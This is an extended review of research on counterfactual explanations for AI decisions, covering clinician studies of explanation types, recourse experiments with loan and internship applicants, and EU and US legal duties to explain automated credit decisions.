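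The counterfactuals may also have suited this task badly. In one example, the patient would have been at lower risk with a lower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less supplemental oxygen. Clinicians can't directly set most of these values, and turning down the oxygen could be dangerous. Nurses and doctors know this, so they are unlikely to treat the counterfactual as advice, but they may not see the use of being told that a patient would be at lower risk if she were less sick. A contrast with a similar patient who was not at high risk might have been more useful.

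Yet 18 of the 39 participants wanted to see several types of explanation together. Of those 18, 15 included counterfactuals, and the same number included feature attribution. People who wouldn't choose a counterfactual as their only explanation may still want one alongside others.

Physicians and nurses also reacted differently. Physicians rated explanations as more important after using them (their average rose from 1.50 to 1.89, p = .017), while the nurses' average stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses more often follow set protocols, which an explanation is unlikely to change. If so, the difference depends on the job rather than on how much a person knows.

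Earlier clinical evidence is mixed. In March 2023, Rosenbacke and colleagues searched for studies of how explanations affect clinicians' trust in AI and found only ten that met their criteria. Five reported that explanations increased trust, two found that they could raise or lower it, and three found no clear effect. The studies included between two and 295 physicians each, and all had at least a moderate risk of bias.

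Clinicians don't always dislike counterfactuals. Naiseh and colleagues showed 41 medical practitioners four kinds of explanation for an AI's advice about chemotherapy prescriptions. The practitioners found counterfactuals and examples of similar cases easier to understand than the other two kinds. But explanations also made them more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations, without helping them spot the wrong ones. None of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust would have been appropriate, so an increase in trust isn't necessarily an improvement.

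### When two explanations disagree

Clinicians who see several explanations together may find that the explanations conflict. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about this, showing them a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient's condition is likely to trigger an alarm. Two explanation methods each listed the three factors that contributed most to the prediction.

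In one scenario, the first method's main factor matched the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, while none of the second method's factors did. In the other scenario, both methods found the right factor but ranked it differently. The disagreement mostly didn't bother the clinicians. They expected to examine the patient anyway and cared more about whether the warning was accurate. Three of them pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same clinical decision.

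Some disagreements could still cause trouble. The senior doctor who dismissed the conflict between methods also said that information presented out of context "is sufficient to make me less certain". Two other clinicians worried about ambiguous factors. A clinician can ignore conflicting explanations of why a patient is deteriorating if she would act the same way in either case, but not if one suggests an infection and the other a bleed.

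The prediction was correct in both scenarios, which probably made it easier for clinicians to tolerate conflicting explanations. If it had been a false alarm, the conflict might have given them a useful reason to doubt the prediction, or they might have picked the explanation they found plausible and ignored the other. Rahman and colleagues call for research on cases where the system's prediction conflicts with what the clinician expects.

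They also conclude that explanations matter most to junior staff and when a tool is new, and matter less as people gain experience with it. This is plausible but largely a forecast. Each clinician was interviewed once, and the decision support tools some of them had used were not based on AI. Only two of the 14 mentioned that experience affects the need for explanations. A study that followed the same clinicians for a year could show whether they stop reading the explanations, and whether they miss more errors after they stop.

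### Knowledge of AI and habits of thought

Evidence about knowledge of AI is harder to find. Celar and Byrne varied the subject matter, and Lee and Chew compared groups that differed in clinical training. In the survey by Brown and colleagues, clinicians with more prior trust in AI models reported understanding the explanations better (p = .047), but people can trust a technology without knowing how it works.

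Tešić and Hahn's warning about correlation amounted to a very short lesson about AI, and it made people less willing to base advice on a counterfactual. A fuller test of such lessons would teach half of a group of doctors and half of a group of lay people how counterfactuals work, to see whether the lesson helps people who can't judge the medical content for themselves.

In a study that Rosenbacke and colleagues review, Naiseh and colleagues watched physicians and pharmacists use explanations of cancer treatment advice and found two common errors. Some skipped the explanation because it seemed redundant, irrelevant or too slow to read. Others misunderstood it or read it only to confirm their first judgement.

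Expertise doesn't prevent either error and could make the second one worse. Of the 14 Australian clinicians, 12 said they trust a tool more when it agrees with their own reasoning. This is sensible when their reasoning is good, but an explanation that matches a doctor's mistake will also seem trustworthy, and an experienced doctor may have more confidence in her first impression. Rahman and colleagues expect senior staff to use AI mainly to confirm what they think, and to look at explanations mostly when the system surprises them.

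Open-mindedness, which training in a subject doesn't guarantee, may also affect who benefits from a contrastive explanation. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, open-minded people made better later decisions than others after reading explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the one they were predicted to make.

### Adding what the user knows

Users can also add their own knowledge to an explanation. The invented bank's applicant, who has an income of 30 and a debt of 10, may know that she can't earn more than 35. If she enters that limit, the closest approval by the bank's measure is an income of 35 with a debt of 7.5, which scores 1.75 − 0.75 = 1. The bank couldn't have found this limit in its data, because the limit depends on her job.

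Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, tested User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanation (UFCE), a method that lets the user set limits on which inputs may change and by how much. UFCE estimates how strongly the inputs are related, then searches within those limits for the nearest case that would get the desired result, changing one, two or three inputs.

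The researchers compared UFCE with DiCE, which can also accept ranges, and with a control group that received no explanation. Participants played a version of the Alien Zoo in which they chose leaves from five plants to feed an alien on a limited budget. Those in the two explanation groups entered ranges for each plant, and a Help button offered suggestions when their choices failed. The control group had no Help button. The researchers analysed data from 70 of the 101 participants, of whom 20 used UFCE, 26 used DiCE and 24 were in the control group. They chose people without basic knowledge of AI, so the results don't show how specialists would use either method.

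Both explanation groups were better than the control group at identifying the plants that mattered, with no significant difference between UFCE and DiCE. The UFCE group scored higher in the game than the DiCE group (p = .022), which did better than the control group. DiCE users more often changed the two plants that made no difference. As in the earlier Alien Zoo experiment, copying may account for part of the gap between the explanation groups and the control group.

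Suffian and colleagues conclude that people relied more on UFCE's suggestions than on DiCE's. This conclusion rests mainly on one questionnaire item, "I did not use the suggestions", for which agreement averaged 2.25 out of 5 among UFCE users and 2.83 among DiCE users (p = .026). The two groups gave almost identical answers when asked how often they had used the Help button. They differed significantly on only 4 of the 16 questionnaire items comparing them, and none of those differences would remain significant after a standard correction for 16 tests.

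Questionnaires are a weak way to measure reliance. Röber and colleagues avoided them partly because critics consider self-report scales unreliable and prone to bias. In the alien game, the researchers could have recorded each suggestion and checked whether the player's next choice followed it.

Even if people did rely more on UFCE, the experiment can't show that their reliance was appropriate. The higher scores suggest that following the suggestions was usually a good idea, but Suffian and colleagues didn't deliberately include bad advice for people to reject. Bad advice was also unlikely to arise by accident, because the model that approved a suggested diet also determined the alien's health. A suggestion that flipped the model's result therefore succeeded by definition, as it would with the bank's model but not with a medical prediction.

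The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of user feedback, because both methods used the players' ranges. UFCE might have done better because of how it searches. To measure the effect of feedback, researchers would have to compare the same method with and without the ranges. Kölmel and colleagues' experiment is a reason for caution about assuming that feedback helps, since giving students control over the search didn't improve their understanding.

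Users can also enter the wrong limits. The applicant may rule out a second job that she could easily get, and the program will then never suggest it. The risk is greater for a doctor, who could exclude the evidence she most needs to see. If she is sure that a patient has pneumonia and sets the program to leave the swollen ankles unchanged, it can't show her that the system would also have diagnosed pneumonia if the ankles weren't swollen. She would miss the finding that separates the two diagnoses, even though the explanation would be correct within the limits she set.

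## Rejected applicants: recourse experiments and legal duties

Unlike a doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis, a rejected loan applicant can't ignore the decision. She may want to change something and apply again, and a counterfactual explanation seems well suited to helping her do that. If the bank recorded her income as £3,000 instead of £30,000, she mainly needs to see the data it used, and a counterfactual helps her find the error only if it happens to mention her income. If the bank had the right facts but used them unfairly, she needs to know enough about its reasons to contest the decision.

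The rejected applicant will probably also get less information than the doctor, because banks worry that applicants will game their models. Most experiments on recourse therefore have to test which explanation helps people most without revealing the whole model.

### When the system doesn't know the applicant's circumstances

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) gives the example of an applicant who learns that she would have got a loan if she had earned $10,000 more. She can't work extra shifts because she has children to look after, but the bank has no data on that. She might have been able to use less of her credit limit instead, by paying for some purchases with a debit card, but the explanation doesn't mention this. Causal recourse has the same weakness, since its equations leave out any variable that nobody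 has added.

To test how much this matters, the researchers asked people recruited online to play career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student was rated from 0 to 5 stars in each of four skills. Participants chose up to four courses for the student to take over three semesters, and each course added one star. The students were short of money and at risk of eviction, so the plan had to get them accepted as soon as possible. Participants earned 5 cents for a successful plan that took two semesters, the fastest possible, and 1 cent for one that took three.

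Participants saw an explanation of each rejection, presented as feedback from the hiring manager. A counterfactual showed the most similar set of ratings that would have been accepted. Reason codes, a format lenders already use, listed the three most important skills in order, without target ratings.

A simple formula determined which students were accepted. One star in the most important skill added 0.8 to a student's score, as much as one star in each of the next two skills (0.5 + 0.3). A participant could therefore sometimes replace a course that came too late with two others. The formula did not include the timetable. In half of the tasks in the first experiment, a student could finish the courses listed in the counterfactual within two semesters. In the other half, these courses took three semesters, although a different successful combination took only two.

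The second experiment compared reason codes with feature attributions, which showed each skill's importance as a bar. The third compared them with a pair of counterfactuals.

| Experiment | Explanation | Students accepted | Semesters when the timetable fitted | Semesters when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (100 people) | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
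| 2 (100 people) | Feature attribution | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 (102 people) | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

Upadhyay and colleagues found no significant difference in acceptance between students given a single counterfactual and those given reason codes, though they had expected counterfactuals to get more students accepted. When the courses named in the counterfactual didn't fit the timetable, it delayed successful students by almost half a semester (p < .0001). Most participants chose the courses it named. Participants given reason codes mentioned time more often when describing their choices, and many moved on to the second most important skill if courses in the first came too late.

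Feature attributions contain more information than reason codes but led to slightly slower plans when the timetable didn't fit (p = .01). Some participants seem to have chosen to wait for the top skill because its bar was long.

Participants got many more students accepted with two counterfactuals than with reason codes. They also made faster plans on an additional timetable that suited one of the two counterfactuals (2.13 semesters against 2.34). When neither counterfactual suited the timetable, participants still mostly followed one of them, and some felt they had no choice.

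The semester averages include only accepted students, so they leave out everyone whose plan was fast but failed. Suppose the overall acceptance rates in Experiment 3 also held when the timetable didn't fit. Of every 100 students, about 46 would then have been accepted after two semesters with reason codes, compared with about 4 with two counterfactuals. But 28 would have been rejected again with reason codes, compared with only 12 with counterfactuals. A student facing eviction might reasonably take the greater risk of rejection, while a borrower in no hurry might prefer to wait.

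About three-quarters of participants preferred counterfactuals to reason codes in both experiments that compared the two. They liked having exact numbers. As with SafeLimit, participants didn't always prefer the explanation that helped them most.

Upadhyay and colleagues regard their results as proof that counterfactuals can fail, and argue that real life involves many more unknown circumstances than a course timetable does. This is fair, but the experiments can't show how often this happens, because the researchers designed the timetables to conflict with the counterfactuals. The participants were also planning for imaginary students.

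The reason codes may also have been unusually helpful. They ranked skills by how much each extra star was worth, which was the same for every student and is what someone needs to know to plan improvements. A lender might instead list the factors that lowered an applicant's score most, which she may be unable to change.

Letting applicants enter their own limits, as Suffian and colleagues' method does, might work better. A counsellor who ruled out late courses would get a counterfactual that avoided them. Upadhyay and colleagues recommend testing GAM Coach, an interactive tool of this kind. Its users preferred personalised plans to default ones, but the studies mostly measured opinions.

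### Ranges and formats

A range of values may be easier to fit around an applicant's circumstances than an exact figure. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024), VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues tested both on 252 American adults, who imagined that a bank had refused them loans. The decisions came from a collection of decision trees that used the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, and the loan's size and term. Half of the participants saw counterfactuals with one value for each of these four factors. The others saw a range for each, and any combination of values within the ranges was certain to be approved. The explanation appeared as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines.

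Participants answered 12 questions. Some asked which of three changes was most likely to get the loan, and others asked for the result of a new application. The rest described an approved application and asked which detail, if changed slightly, would most likely lead to a refusal. This is useful to know because an applicant's finances may change while the bank processes her new application.

People given ranges answered an average of 9.24 questions correctly, compared with 5.46 for people given single points. They also felt they understood the system better and were more confident in their predictions. Using number lines instead of sentences had no significant effect on understanding, but people took about 6 minutes to answer the questions with number lines, compared with 8 with sentences.

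This is a much larger advantage than Röber and colleagues found for ranges over points in their house-price experiment. The questions probably explain much of it. Participants could see the explanation while they answered, so those with ranges could often just check whether a new figure fell inside them, while those with points had to guess. Of the 125 people given points, 45 said they judged an application by how close it was to the altered case, which is unreliable because a close case can still be on the wrong side of the boundary.

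The experiment therefore shows that people can use the extra information in a range, but not that they learn more about how the system works. A rejected applicant may not need to learn more, but she does need changes she can make. A range of acceptable incomes is no more useful to her than a single figure if she can't raise her income at all. The experiment didn't test this, because participants didn't have to carry out any of the changes.

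Ranges also did not explain why the system required particular values, which was a common source of confusion (69 people across both groups). Some explanations, for example, suggested asking for a larger loan. One participant understood why the bank had rejected the loan but added that "WHY those criteria are valid does not make sense". VanNostrand and colleagues point out that a minimum loan size can be reasonable, since a bank may not make money on very small loans. But a counterfactual gives the criterion without the reason for it, so a few participants suspected that the system was predatory.

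These people wanted a justification. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that explanations should include one, because people need to know a system's rationale to judge its legitimacy and decide how to contest its results. Having to justify a preference for larger loans might also show a bank that it has no good reason for the preference.

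### The right to an explanation in the EU

The leading European ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The bureau told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that the operator had relied on.

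The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that are entirely automated. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU ruled in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to give somebody a contract. So the bureau had to explain its score even though the operator had refused the contract.

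In the Austrian case, the CJEU held that the woman had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the bureau had actually applied to her data. The main purpose of this right is to let people give their own view of a decision and contest it. The explanation must therefore be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself.

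The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues had proposed such statements eight years earlier.

But "could" doesn't make counterfactuals compulsory, and one may not be enough. According to the same release, the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Suppose a bureau scores people by age, address and payment history. If it tells a woman only that she would have passed with one fewer late payment, she won't learn that her age and address also counted. A list of the data used, with several counterfactuals or a range, would come closer to what the court describes.

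The explanation must also describe the procedure that the bureau actually applied, so an invalid counterfactual would fail this requirement. If a company claims the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An authority with enough access could also test the counterfactual for her.

A credit bureau can calculate what would have raised the woman's score, but not what would have got her the contract, unless it knows which score the phone operator required.

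### What lenders have to explain

Three other laws are relevant to rejected loan applicants. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act includes a right to an explanation of decisions based on systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including most credit scoring of individuals. The Act is taking effect in stages. New EU rules on consumer credit will apply from 20 November 2026. In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending.

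| Law | What the applicant can get | What a counterfactual could provide | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision | An input that affected the system's result | How much the lender's staff relied on that result |
| EU consumer credit rules | A clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and risks, and a human review on request | Part of the logic | The risks, and the review itself |
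| US Regulation B | The specific principal reasons for the refusal | At best, the name of one relevant factor | Which factors mattered most |

Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help. For these, a counterfactual can be right about the system's output but wrong about the decision. Suppose a loan officer sees a low score and also dislikes the applicant's business plan. Rerunning the model with a higher income produces a high enough score, but the officer might still have refused the loan because of the plan.

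Under the consumer credit rules, the applicant can also give the lender her own view and have a person review the assessment. A counterfactual could help her prepare by exposing an error in the lender's record, but if all its figures look right, it gives her little basis for a challenge.

The invented bank's formula, 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt, shows how a counterfactual can differ from a principal reason. Regulation B's official commentary allows several ways of finding the principal reasons, including comparing the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed.

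Suppose that people who just pass have an average income of 45 and an average debt of 12, while the applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 10. Income adds 2.25 to their score and 1.5 to hers, so she scores 0.75 lower than they do on income. Debt takes 1.2 off their score and 1.0 off hers, so she scores 0.2 higher on debt. The principal reason for her refusal is her income. But if the program measures distance in pounds, the closest counterfactual is to cut her debt by 5. This is valid and may be good advice, yet it changes the factor on which she was already doing better than people who got the loan.

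A lender that used this counterfactual as its statement of reasons would probably not comply with Regulation B. "Your income was too low" would be a better answer. It wouldn't tell her how much more she needed to earn, but Regulation B doesn't require that. The regulation also doesn't let the lender tell her only that her score was too low. A letter that gave both the principal reason and a counterfactual, and made clear which was which, would serve her better than either alone.

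### A score that people can recalculate

Another option is to simplify the model so that it needs much less explaining. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau in the 2023 ruling, did this in March 2026. It replaced an approach that used about 250 data points with a score based on 12 published criteria, which people can use to recalculate their own results.

An applicant who can do the calculation doesn't need a program to choose a counterfactual for her. She can test any change, including changes that suit circumstances the bureau doesn't know about. In the internship experiment, a participant with the formula could have checked every combination of courses against the timetable. The applicant can also find some errors, because if her result differs from the bureau's, one of them has used the wrong data or made a mistake.

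However, publishing the calculation doesn't reveal the score a particular lender requires or what else will change when an applicant acts. Causal recourse tries to account for those other changes. A simple score can also be unfair, though people will find it easier to notice a criterion they want to contest.

Simplifying the score could also make it predict missed payments less accurately. Lenders might then refuse some reliable borrowers or approve people who can't afford their loans. The size of this effect depends on the data, and a bureau would have to compare the old and new scores on the same borrowers to measure it.

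SCHUFA's reform alone can't show whether published criteria help applicants. If more people get loans afterwards, the reason might be the new score, a change in lenders' policies or a better economy. Even if the new score is responsible, the gain may come from how it ranks people rather than from their ability to recalculate it. A better test would give some people the calculator and others only their score, then compare how many in each group corrected an error or later obtained a loan.

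### Fewer appeals

Explanations can also make people more willing to accept a bad result. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from UCD Smurfit business school in Dublin, describes an experiment in which 859 adults in the UK imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some learned how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation.

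People given an explanation were more confident that the process was reliable (4.22 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.82 without one) and less inclined to appeal. Intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 when people were told how the AI worked and 4.33 when they were told how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute much of the increase in trust to people feeling that the court had treated them with respect.

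The experiment didn't test counterfactuals specifically. They might have a different effect, because someone who reads that changing one fact would have won her case may be more eager to argue about that fact.

A court might welcome fewer appeals, but people benefit only if the appeals they give up would have failed. Someone who accepts a wrong ruling because the explanation was respectful is worse off than if she had stayed angry. This resembles overreliance, except that the decision she accepts is about herself. To detect this, researchers would have to report the intention to appeal separately for correct and incorrect rulings. The press release gives only overall averages and doesn't mention whether the imagined rulings were correct.

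Laws can't settle the question either, because a lender can comply fully without a single applicant getting a better decision. They establish what a lender owes an applicant, and the CJEU ruling gives good reasons for requiring it. Researchers could learn more from a lender that randomly assigned rejected applicants to receive principal reasons, counterfactuals or both. They could count how many people found errors, successfully contested the refusal or got a loan when they reapplied, and how many spent months following advice that didn't work.
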